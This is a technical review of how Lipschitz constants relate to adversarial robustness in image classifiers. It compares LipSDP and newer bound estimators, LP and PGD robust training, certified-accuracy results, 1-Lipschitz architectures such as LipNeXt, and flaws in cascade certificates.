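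Near agreement between LipSDP-Network's bounds and the naive lower bound is no evidence that the bounds are accurate. In the tanh network both are zero, although the true constant is about 1. Fazlyab and colleagues had noted this near agreement in their preprint, and it seemed to show that the bounds were very accurate.

The remedy is to restrict T to diagonal matrices, as LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already do. Pauli and colleagues used this corrected form to train networks with a penalty or limit on the Lipschitz bound.

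Fazlyab and colleagues do not state in their text which LipSDP variant they used to compare training methods. LipSDP-Neuron seems most likely, because they used it for their other MNIST comparison and described LipSDP-Network as impractical for large networks. However, the networks in the robust-training experiments were small. LipSDP-Network needs only 1,275 multipliers for one with 50 hidden units, and they ran it on a random network with 100 units. If they also used LipSDP-Network to compare training methods, the reported values may be lower than the true constants.

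### The robust-training experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues ran three experiments on robustly trained, fully connected networks, all using MNIST. They held back 20% of the images for testing.

| Hidden layers | What they compared | Test accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ordinary training with Adam; LP and PGD training at two values of ε | At least 95% for every network | Lower Lipschitz bounds after LP and PGD training |
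| Three, with 100, 50 and 20 units | Safe ℓ∞ radii around correctly classified test images | 97% for every network | Lower Lipschitz bounds guarantee larger safe radii at a given margin |
| One, with 50 units | LP and PGD training at a range of ε, for a fixed number of epochs | Falls as ε grows | The Lipschitz bound falls along with accuracy for both methods |

The first experiment is the most direct evidence that both methods lower the constant. Fazlyab and colleagues call the decrease significant, but they present the bounds only as a chart. Their text gives no values and does not rank LP against PGD training. It also does not mention repeated training runs, so we cannot tell how much the decrease would vary between runs.

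The robust networks had to reach 95% accuracy, so their lower Lipschitz bounds can't be explained by a failure to distinguish the digits. Accuracy could still differ between networks, however. A network with 95% accuracy makes two and a half times as many errors as one with 98%, and some of the reduction in the Lipschitz bound might come from fitting the data less closely.

The robust networks might also just have smaller scores, which would lower the constant without changing any prediction. The second experiment avoids this problem because rescaling the scores changes the margin and the Lipschitz bound by the same factor, which leaves the safe radius unchanged. It also used a deeper network and a single accuracy level of 97%. It is the closest of the three experiments to a fair comparison, although the radii depend on the margins as well as the constant.

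Fazlyab and colleagues describe the third experiment as showing how much robustness a fixed classifier can handle before its accuracy plummets. The joint fall in accuracy and the Lipschitz bound could also mean that the networks had begun to give every image nearly the same scores. The networks' small size could have contributed to this, and so could the fixed number of epochs, which may end training too early at large ε. The result therefore does not show that a larger ε lowers the Lipschitz constant of a network that still classifies well.

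In a fourth comparison, Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to 97% accuracy, some with ReLUs and some with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. The leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz constants, so comparisons between training methods need to use the same network design.

### How far these results support a ranking

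Ranking the two methods at equal ε would be misleading even with exact values from the charts, because LP training is effectively stricter, as shown earlier. Choosing ε separately for each method so that their clean accuracies match would make the comparison more informative.

A fall in an upper bound also does not prove that the true constant fell. With one hidden layer, the half bound above shows that the ordinary network's true constant is at least ½‖W₂W₁‖₂. If the robust network's LipSDP bound is below that value, its true constant must be lower than the ordinary network's. Fazlyab and colleagues do not give the numbers needed for this check in their text.

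We also can't infer much from small fully connected MNIST networks about the convolutional networks that people usually train with these methods. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues may be one exception to the pattern, because its threshold filters and large second-layer weights could make its output change steeply at inputs away from the data.

### Steepness near the test images

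Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured local steepness on larger networks and four datasets. They compared ordinary training with PGD training and several related methods, but did not include LP training. For each test image xᵢ, they searched the ε-ball for the point x′ᵢ with the steepest average slope from xᵢ, and then averaged the results over n test images:

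$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

The search works like PGD, with 10 steps of size ε/5, but maximizes this ratio instead of the loss. Since it may miss the steepest direction, its result is a lower bound, whereas LipSDP gives an upper bound.

| Images and network | ε | Ordinary training | PGD training | Reduction factor | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, PGD |
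|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 67.25 | 8.84 | 7.6 | 99.20% | 99.31% |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 23.06 | 6.09 | 3.8 | 99.51% | 99.48% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 149.82 | 16.51 | 9.1 | 95.85% | 91.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 425.71 | 26.23 | 16.2 | 93.81% | 83.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes) | 0.005 | 32,228.51 | 287.97 | 112 | 93.47% | 90.33% |

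PGD training reduced the estimated Lipschitz constant in every case. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changed, so a loss of accuracy cannot explain the decrease there. On the other datasets, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points, but the estimates fell so much that the accuracy loss is unlikely to be the main cause.

Part of the reduction in Lipschitz constants could still come from the scale of the scores, because Yang and colleagues do not divide the constants by the margin. The ordinary networks classified every MNIST and CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so training may have kept increasing the scale of their scores.

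These values are not comparable with LipSDP bounds, which use the ℓ2 norm for both inputs and scores. Yang and colleagues measure input changes with the ℓ∞ norm and score changes with the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, a network with an ℓ2 constant of 1 can have a value of up to √784 × √10, or about 89, by their measure. Their estimate of 67.25 for the smaller MNIST network is therefore compatible with an ℓ2 constant below 1.

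The measurements of Yang and colleagues also average over images, so a few very steep places have little effect on the result, whereas the steepest place alone determines the global constant. They therefore support the argument that PGD training penalises slopes near the data, but they do not rule out steep slopes between the classes.

### Variants of PGD training

Yang and colleagues also tested TRADES, a variant of PGD training that adds a penalty, weighted by β, on differences between a network's outputs for the original and perturbed images. Increasing β from 1 to 3 to 6 lowered the local Lipschitz estimate from 28.01 to 22.42 to 13.05 on CIFAR-10, and from 2,144.66 to 396.67 to 200.90 on Restricted ImageNet. At β = 6, TRADES produced the networks with the lowest estimates in all the comparisons.

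Putting more weight on the perturbed images had a less consistent effect. Robust self-training (RST) combines the loss on clean images with the loss on perturbed ones, weighted by λ. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the local Lipschitz estimate from 20.67 to 23.80, and pure PGD training gave 26.23. On the larger MNIST network, the same change in λ lowered the estimate from 8.27 to 4.55. The increase on CIFAR-10 fits the earlier finding that the robust loss can reward larger scores.

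Gradient regularisation penalises the gradient of the loss directly, without searching for a damaging input, so comparing it with PGD training tests whether PGD training acts like a penalty on slopes. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Lipschitz constant was 28.53 with gradient regularisation, close to the 26.23 with PGD training. The estimate was about three times PGD training's on both Restricted ImageNet (886.75 against 287.97) and the smaller MNIST network (26.05). A gradient penalty therefore seems to explain much of the reduction, but less of it where the loss curves within the perturbation ball. The MNIST radius of 0.1 is relatively large, so the gradient at the image should predict the loss across the ball less well there. Restricted ImageNet has the smallest radius, so its result needs a different explanation.

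Some ordinary training choices had smaller effects, in either direction. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, lowered the estimated Lipschitz constant after PGD training from 16.51 to 11.68 on SVHN but raised it from 26.23 to 31.59 on CIFAR-10. The choice of network had a larger effect, with estimates for the two ordinarily trained MNIST networks differing by almost a factor of 3. So a 20% or 30% difference between two robust training methods could easily come from something other than the robust loss.

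### Newer estimators

LipSDP was too slow and used too much memory for most convolutional networks. In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reformulated LipSDP's semidefinite program as minimising a function that contains the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Their method, LipDiff, does this by gradient descent on a graphics card. It starts from a solution that reproduces the product of norms and improves on it, so stopping early still gives a bound at least as good as that product.

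They compared the methods by bounding the Lipschitz constant of a single class score:

| Network | Product of norms | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 units | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.79 | Out of memory | 14.76 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 35.45 | Out of memory | 14.82 |

On the small network, the product of norms is almost twice the LipSDP bound. This ratio varies between networks, so two training methods could differ in the product of norms but not in a tighter bound. LipSDP ran out of memory on the convolutional MNIST network, on a server with 528 GB. LipDiff needed about 46 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network. For the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, Wang and colleagues had to split the network into parts, but still obtained a bound 73% below the product of norms.

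They compare estimators rather than training methods, but their work makes better measurements of robustly trained networks feasible. Wong and Kolter's LP-trained MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, so a method that can handle the convolutional CIFAR-10 network should handle this one too.

Other estimators avoid semidefinite programming. ECLipsE-Fast goes through the network layer by layer and uses a formula to choose the multipliers in LipSDP's inequality. These multipliers satisfy the inequality, so the resulting bound is valid, but it is usually not the best one. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived several alternative formulas and suggest computing all the resulting bounds and keeping the lowest.

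On MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 units, ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.79 and 19.92. The best of the new formulas lowered them by 3% to 8%, to between 17.32 and 19.04. For random networks with 100 layers of 100 units, a different formula did best and lowered the bound from 74.57 to 67.64. Syed and Hu found no formula that was best for every network. Improvements of this size would hardly affect a comparison of robust and ordinary training if their constants differ several-fold, but they could reverse a ranking of LP and PGD training if their constants are close.

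## Does a smaller Lipschitz constant make a classifier more robust?

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes a classifier more robust only if its margins do not shrink by the same factor. If the margins stay large enough, one can prove that the prediction cannot change within some radius of every image. Researchers have built networks whose constant is fixed in advance, and the best of these can now be certified on most CIFAR-10 test images against small ℓ2 perturbations. LP training and PGD training address ℓ∞ perturbations, for which the same certificates are much weaker.

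### Deriving the certificate

Fazlyab and colleagues prove the ℓ2 safe radius given earlier, m(x)/(√2L), by treating the k scores as a point in k-dimensional space. The prediction changes when this point crosses a plane on which the correct class i and some rival j have equal scores. The vector perpendicular to that plane has +1 in position i and −1 in position j, so its length is √2. The distance from the point to the plane is therefore (fᵢ − fⱼ)/√2. The nearest plane is the one for the highest-scoring rival, at a distance of m(x)/√2.

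A perturbation δ moves the point by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the point cannot reach any of the planes while ‖δ‖₂ is below m(x)/(√2L).

Bounding the steepness of each difference fᵢ − fⱼ, instead of the whole score vector, avoids the factor √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) relates this version to an earlier robustness result by Hein and Andriushchenko. The pairwise version needs a separate bound for every pair of classes, or 45 bounds for the ten digits.

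### Why the constant means little without the margin

Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L gives it a constant of 1 without changing its safe radius, so it is exactly as robust as before.

Suppose one network has L = 10 and a margin of 5 on some image, while another has L = 2 and a margin of 0.5. The certified radii are 0.35 and 0.18, so the network with the larger constant has twice the radius.

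A large margin is just as uninformative if the Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, an ordinary classifier, and for a network with a constant of at most 1. The ResNet's margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The constrained network's margin is only 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

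Comparing Lipschitz constants is also misleading if they belong to different outputs. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has an ℓ2 constant of ½, although earlier literature gave 1. A network's probabilities therefore have a constant at most half that of its scores. A valid certificate has to use the margin and the constant of the same output.

### What the change of norm costs

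Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ costs a factor of 28 on MNIST, so certifying ε = 0.1 requires

$$m(x) > \sqrt2 \times 2.8 \times L \approx 3.96\,L.$$

For L = 5, the margin must be almost 20. Ordinary cross-entropy does almost nothing to push a network to such a margin, since the two-class loss at 20 is already about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the conversion factor is about 55, and certifying ε = 8/255 requires a margin of about 2.5L.

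The factor of 28 for MNIST is a worst case that applies when every pixel affects the margin equally. If only 100 pixels affect it, all equally, the factor is 10. Measuring the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ avoids the conversion from ℓ2. If K is the constant with the ℓ∞ norm for both inputs and scores, each score changes by at most Kε and the margin by at most 2Kε, so the prediction cannot change if m(x) > 2Kε.

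Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, give this condition as m(x) > Kε/2, which is too weak by a factor of four and may only be a misprint. For example, a classifier with the two scores x and −x has K = 1. At x = 0.5 its margin is 1, so it would count as safe under that condition for any ε below 2, but a change of slightly more than 0.5 flips the prediction.

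### Global and local certificates

Unlike a certificate based on the global constant, the LP bound benefits from flat regions around an image.

The two-input example has the same margin, 0.7, at the origin and at (−1, 0), but the certificates differ. All the radii in this table are in ℓ∞:

| Certificate | At (0, 0) | At (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True safe radius | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| LP bound | 0.233 | 0.733 |
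| Margin divided by its global ℓ∞ constant | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fazlyab and colleagues' ℓ2 certificate, converted to ℓ∞ | 0.175 | 0.175 |

At (−1, 0), the LP bound certifies twice the radius that the global ℓ∞ constant does. The global constant certifies the larger radius at the origin, where the steepest slope begins at the image and the triangle relaxation is loose. All these certificates are valid, so one can use the largest for each image.

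On real networks, the local certificate is usually stronger, probably because a network with thousands of ReLUs has many steep regions that lie outside the ε-ball of any given image. The global certificate is faster once L is known, because certifying an image then takes a single forward pass, whereas the LP method has to compute bounds for every hidden unit around every image.

### Building networks with a known constant

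Training networks with a constrained Lipschitz constant can test whether limiting the constant causes robustness. If it does, these networks should be robust even when trained without searching for adversarial examples or using a relaxation.

Most designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant is at most 1, so the product bound for the whole network is also at most 1. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which stretch every direction equally and so remove the main source of looseness in that bound.

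Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the constraint enters:

- **In the loss.** Parseval networks add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, which is zero only when W is orthogonal. The penalty pulls the weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Pauli and colleagues' training method, which penalises or limits the LipSDP bound, works on the whole network instead of each layer.
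- **In the weights.** The network learns unrestricted numbers and a fixed formula turns them into an orthogonal matrix. One formula takes the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. For a 2 × 2 matrix θ, the result is a rotation, and the angle is the only thing left to learn.
- **In the optimiser.** Training starts from orthogonal matrices, and each update moves along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line.

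A fixed constant does not make a network robust by itself, because its margins may be tiny. Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama in 2018, therefore builds the certificate into the loss. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy, typically √2Lε. If mᵣ is the correct score minus the score of rival r, the loss for one image is

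$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{r\ne y} e^{-(m_r-\sqrt2 L\epsilon)}\Big).$$

This loss has the same form as the LP loss, with mᵣ − √2Lε in place of the LP bound Jᵣ. The deduction √2Lε is the same for every image, whereas LP training computes a separate deduction for each. With L held at 1, the network cannot lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, which it can do under both LP and PGD training.

GloRo, a related method, adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up class's score plus √2Lε. The network outputs this class exactly when it cannot certify its prediction, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes rewards both accuracy and certification.

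Randomized smoothing imposes a Lipschitz constant on a finished network of any kind. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and predicts the class that wins most often. If p_A and p_B are the winning shares of the top two classes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, because Ψ⁻¹ of each class's share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The shares have to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and each prediction requires many forward passes.

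Transformers are harder to constrain because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, and the slope of such a product grows without limit as the input grows, like the slope of x². Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Does a global limit exclude useful classifiers?

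A small global Lipschitz constant does not by itself rule out any decision boundary, at least for two classes. Given any boundary, one can define the score as the distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its absolute value at each point is exactly the safe radius. Brau and colleagues call classifiers with this property signed distance classifiers.

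A robust classifier can have a large Lipschitz constant even when another classifier makes the same predictions with a small one. The black-and-white pixel filter from the discussion of ε is an example. At ε = 0.45, its constant is at least 10. If an output of 0.5 separates the classes, the global certificate for a black pixel is at most 0.5/10 = 0.05, although the true radius is 0.5. The score x − 0.5 has the same decision boundary but a constant of 1, so it certifies the full 0.5.

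Whether a particular type of network can represent that classifier is a separate question. Anil and colleagues credit Huster and co-authors (2018) with a proof that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot approximate even the absolute value |x|. Normally one would write

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

A two-layer network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weights of each layer then have norm √2. Dividing both layers by √2 to meet a norm limit of 1 leaves only |x|/2. The slope is halved because one of the two ReLUs is always off and blocks part of the signal. Anil and colleagues prove more generally that a ReLU network under this constraint must be linear if its slope is 1 almost everywhere.

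Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values in each group instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the gradient's length. With the same scaled first layer, a group contains x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine them into exactly |x|.

Anil and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function. They report that these networks consistently outperformed norm-constrained ReLU networks in their experiments, including on provable robustness. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses ℓ∞ geometry and does not immediately extend to ℓ2. They add that results of this type cover only functions with a single output, while a classifier has one score per class.

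ReLUs also work if the network has skip connections. The layer x − 2ReLU(x), for example, equals −|x| and is 1-Lipschitz. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and co-authors showed in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

The constraint is particularly severe in ℓ∞, because the absolute weights of each unit can sum to at most 1. A first-layer unit that weights all 784 MNIST pixels equally gives each a weight of about 0.0013, so a pen stroke covering 50 pixels changes its output by only 0.064. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can change the output by 0.1, which is enough to cancel the stroke's effect. The unit can respond more strongly by concentrating its weight on fewer pixels, so a limit on the ℓ∞ constant favours sparse weights, as the ℓ1 penalty in LP training does.

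### A test with a loosely enforced limit

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested a less computationally demanding constraint on small convolutional networks. Their method adds Gaussian noise to each training image and penalises the network if its last hidden layer's outputs for the original and noisy images are more than L times as far apart as the images themselves. They set L to 0.032 and compared several final layers, or heads, on top of the same hidden layers.

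The best results came from a head that assigns each image to the class of the nearest prototype image. On MNIST, a Lipschitz-trained network with this head kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while every unconstrained network fell to nearly zero. With the usual softmax head, Lipschitz training roughly doubled the average ℓ2 change needed to flip a prediction on MNIST, from 0.91 to 1.79.

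Khan and colleagues conclude that, with a softmax head, Lipschitz training brought almost no gain on datasets other than MNIST. However, in the results section they describe clear gains at small ε on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, while in the discussion they say there was no improvement on CIFAR-10.

This is weak evidence against the Lipschitz explanation because the networks often violated the limit. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded it, with an average stretch of 0.081. Random noise is unlikely to point in the steepest direction, so the true constant was probably much higher than the measured stretch.

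Score scaling is another problem, because the penalty applies to the hidden layers but not to the head. Training can therefore enlarge the weights of a softmax head to compensate for smaller distances in the last hidden layer, and the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant for the whole network may hardly change. The gain on MNIST shows that the compensation was incomplete there.

Enforcing the constraint more strictly made these networks much less accurate. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 reduced violations on CIFAR-10 from all sampled pairs to 40% of them, but clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 67.0%. On Imagenette, clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 30.7%. Networks designed around the constraint do much better.

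### The best certified results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a 1-Lipschitz architecture with up to two billion parameters. Its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. The network combines information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels of the image by one position instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

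The table compares LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including AOL (2022), which uses almost orthogonal layers, and BRONet (2025), which builds orthogonal convolutions. It gives their CIFAR-10 results, including certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. Some networks were also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
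|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra data matters more than the choice between BRONet and LipNeXt. Without it, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 added about 5% to certified accuracy.

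On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 41.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%. BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, but it also used artificial images, which LipNeXt did not use for this result. The improvement is much larger at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet.

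LipNeXt's training neither searches for adversarial inputs nor relaxes the network's activations, so these results show that limiting the Lipschitz constant while rewarding large margins is enough to produce certified robustness. They do not prove that LP-trained or PGD-trained networks are robust for the same reason. Those networks could instead be robust because they are flat around the data, like the steep pixel filter.

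The results also look less impressive when converted to ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees safety only for ℓ∞ changes up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. At an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which corresponds to 1.95/255 in ℓ∞, the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8%. In 2018, Wong and colleagues' LP-trained residual network certified 53.89% at 2/255 without artificial images. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipNeXt, which was trained for ℓ2 and may be safer in ℓ∞ than the converted radius guarantees.

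### When the certificate itself is wrong

The certificate divides by L, so underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. Many methods estimate a layer's largest singular value with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the certified radius is about 22% too large.

Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited errors in GloRo's reference implementation. The program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Gram iteration, another way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches that value from above and so avoids the error of underestimating it.

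Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. LipNeXt approximates the matrix exponential in its updates and uses low-precision arithmetic, so its matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, and the optimiser corrects them once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that with such training, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Rounding errors can also affect the LP bound, since computers evaluate it in finite precision too.

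## How accurate are the networks on clean, attacked and certified tests?

At large radii, PGD training keeps far more clean accuracy than LP training. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the two methods give almost the same robustness in networks of identical design, but the LP-trained network's robustness is much easier to prove. Most published figures can't be compared this directly, because they are attacked accuracies for PGD training and certified accuracies for LP training.

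### The founding results

These figures are from 2018, and the networks differ from row to row. Wong and Kolter trained the first network, Wong and colleagues trained the other four LP networks, and Mądry and colleagues trained the two PGD networks. A dash marks a figure they did not report.

| Training | Images and ε | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | MNIST, 0.1 | Small: 2 convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters), 100 fully connected units | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
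| LP | MNIST, 0.1 | Large: 4 convolutional layers (32 to 64 filters), 2 layers of 512 units | 98.92% | – | 96.33% |
| LP | MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 85.13% | – | 56.90% |
| LP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Residual, 16 to 64 filters | 68.28% | – | 53.89% |
| LP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual, 16 to 64 filters | 28.67% | – | 21.78% |
| PGD | MNIST, 0.3 | 2 convolutional layers (32 and 64 filters), 1,024 units | 98.8% | 89.3% | – |
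| PGD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual, up to 640 filters | 87.3% | 45.8% | – |

Clean accuracy involves no attack or bound, so the clean column can be compared directly, apart from differences between the networks. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the LP-trained network misclassifies 14.87% of clean digits, and the PGD-trained network misclassifies 1.2%. This LP-trained network is smaller than the PGD-trained one, but the large LP-trained network still misclassifies 12.61%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the LP-trained network classifies only 28.67% of clean images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

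The price in clean accuracy depends heavily on the data. Wong and Kolter trained ordinary and LP networks on four datasets:

| Data and ε | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, LP | Attacked, LP | Certified, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.93% | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 0.1 | 90.64% | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| HAR (human activity from smartphone sensors), 0.05 | 95.05% | 92.20% | 78.48% | 78.10% |
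| SVHN, 0.01 | 83.99% | 79.62% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

Robust training with a radius of 0.1 lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by more than 12 points on Fashion-MNIST, with the same network design. The gap between attacked and certified accuracy is smallest on HAR, at 0.4 points. The HAR network has a single hidden layer, so the limits on its ReLU inputs are exact. The other three networks have more layers, and their gaps range from 1.7 to 6.9 points.

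Network design also affects accuracy, even when the training method is the same. Wong and colleagues varied the width of LP-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. Certified accuracy was 93.49% for the narrowest network, 95.21% at eight times that width and 94.73% at sixteen times. They attribute the decline to overfitting. Increasing the number of convolutional layers from two to six raised certified accuracy from 94.72% to 95.80%. Differences of a point or two between papers may therefore come from network design rather than the training method.

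LP training also works for ℓ2 perturbations, with an ℓ2 norm in place of the ℓ1 norm in the dual bound. On CIFAR-10, the residual network of Wong and colleagues reached 51.96% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 61.20% clean accuracy. By 2022, the 1-Lipschitz AOL network had reached 64.0% certified accuracy at the same radius, with higher clean accuracy.

### Why attacked and certified accuracy cannot be ranked

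The two CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 don't show whether the PGD-trained or the LP-trained network is more robust. The PGD-trained network's 45.8% is its attacked accuracy, an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, while the LP-trained network's 21.78% is its certified accuracy, a lower bound. The true values could be 40% and 22%, respectively, or 15% and 22%. One network would be shown to be more robust only if its certified accuracy exceeded the other's attacked accuracy.

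Tjeng and colleagues measured how far each kind of figure can be from the truth. They took LP-trained MNIST networks of the small design, one for each radius, and their exact verifier reached a verdict on every test image:

| ε | Clean | Attacked (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Certified by the LP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
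| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The PGD attack overestimates robustness and the LP bound underestimates it, and both errors grow with the radius. At ε = 0.1, the errors are 0.3 points for PGD and 1.4 points for the LP bound. At ε = 0.4, they are 9.8 and 13.5 points. PGD was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one was close to the edge of the permitted range.

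In the exact results from Tjeng and colleagues, the large MNIST network's true robust accuracy was at least 75.81%, slightly above the small network's 74.21%. The LP bound reversed this order, giving 58.02% for the large network and 64.97% for the small one. It was much looser on the large network, probably because that network has more layers. Wong and colleagues also certified fewer images with their large MNIST network than with their small one at ε = 0.3. That could be a sign of over-regularisation, but the exact results suggest that a looser bound may explain it instead.

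Attacked accuracy also depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. They also tested attackers who cannot see the network and must prepare their images on a different one. Accuracy under PGD was 64.2% when the images came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy of 87.3%, when they came from an ordinarily trained copy. Each of these figures is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attacker with full access, so only the lowest, 45.8%, is informative about the worst case.

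Comparing both networks' accuracy under attack is fairer. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD at 8/255 on an LP-trained residual network and measured 23.48% accuracy, about half of the PGD-trained network's 45.8%. Their verifier showed that the LP-trained network's true robust accuracy was between 22.40% and 22.71%. The PGD-trained network could be the less robust of the two only if PGD missed adversarial examples for about half of the images it failed to attack. That seems unlikely, because PGD's random starts consistently reached similar losses, but nobody has ruled it out for this network.

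### Cascades and their invalid certificates

Wong and colleagues' best published figures come from cascades, sequences of networks in which each network trains on the images that the previous ones could not certify. At test time, the program runs the networks in the same order and returns the first prediction it can certify.

For the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, cascading raised the reported certified accuracy from 47.25% to 60.65% but lowered clean accuracy from 61.09% to 60.65%. Clean accuracy fell partly because the first network classifies some images correctly but cannot certify them. Those images pass to later networks, which were trained only on images that earlier networks could not certify and may misclassify them.

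However, the cascade's certificates are not valid. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade can certify an image even when a perturbation within ε changes the cascade's prediction, and that this can happen even if every network's own certificates are correct.

This can happen, for example, if the input is a single number and ε = 1. Network A predicts class 5 above zero and class 3 below zero, so it can certify only inputs more than 1 away from zero. Network B predicts class 3 for every input below 10.

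- At 0.9, A has no certificate but B does, so the cascade returns class 3 and certifies it.
- At 1.1, A can certify class 5, so the cascade returns class 5.

A change of 0.2 flips the prediction. B's certificate is correct about B's prediction, but it does not guarantee that the cascade will still use B's answer at a nearby input.

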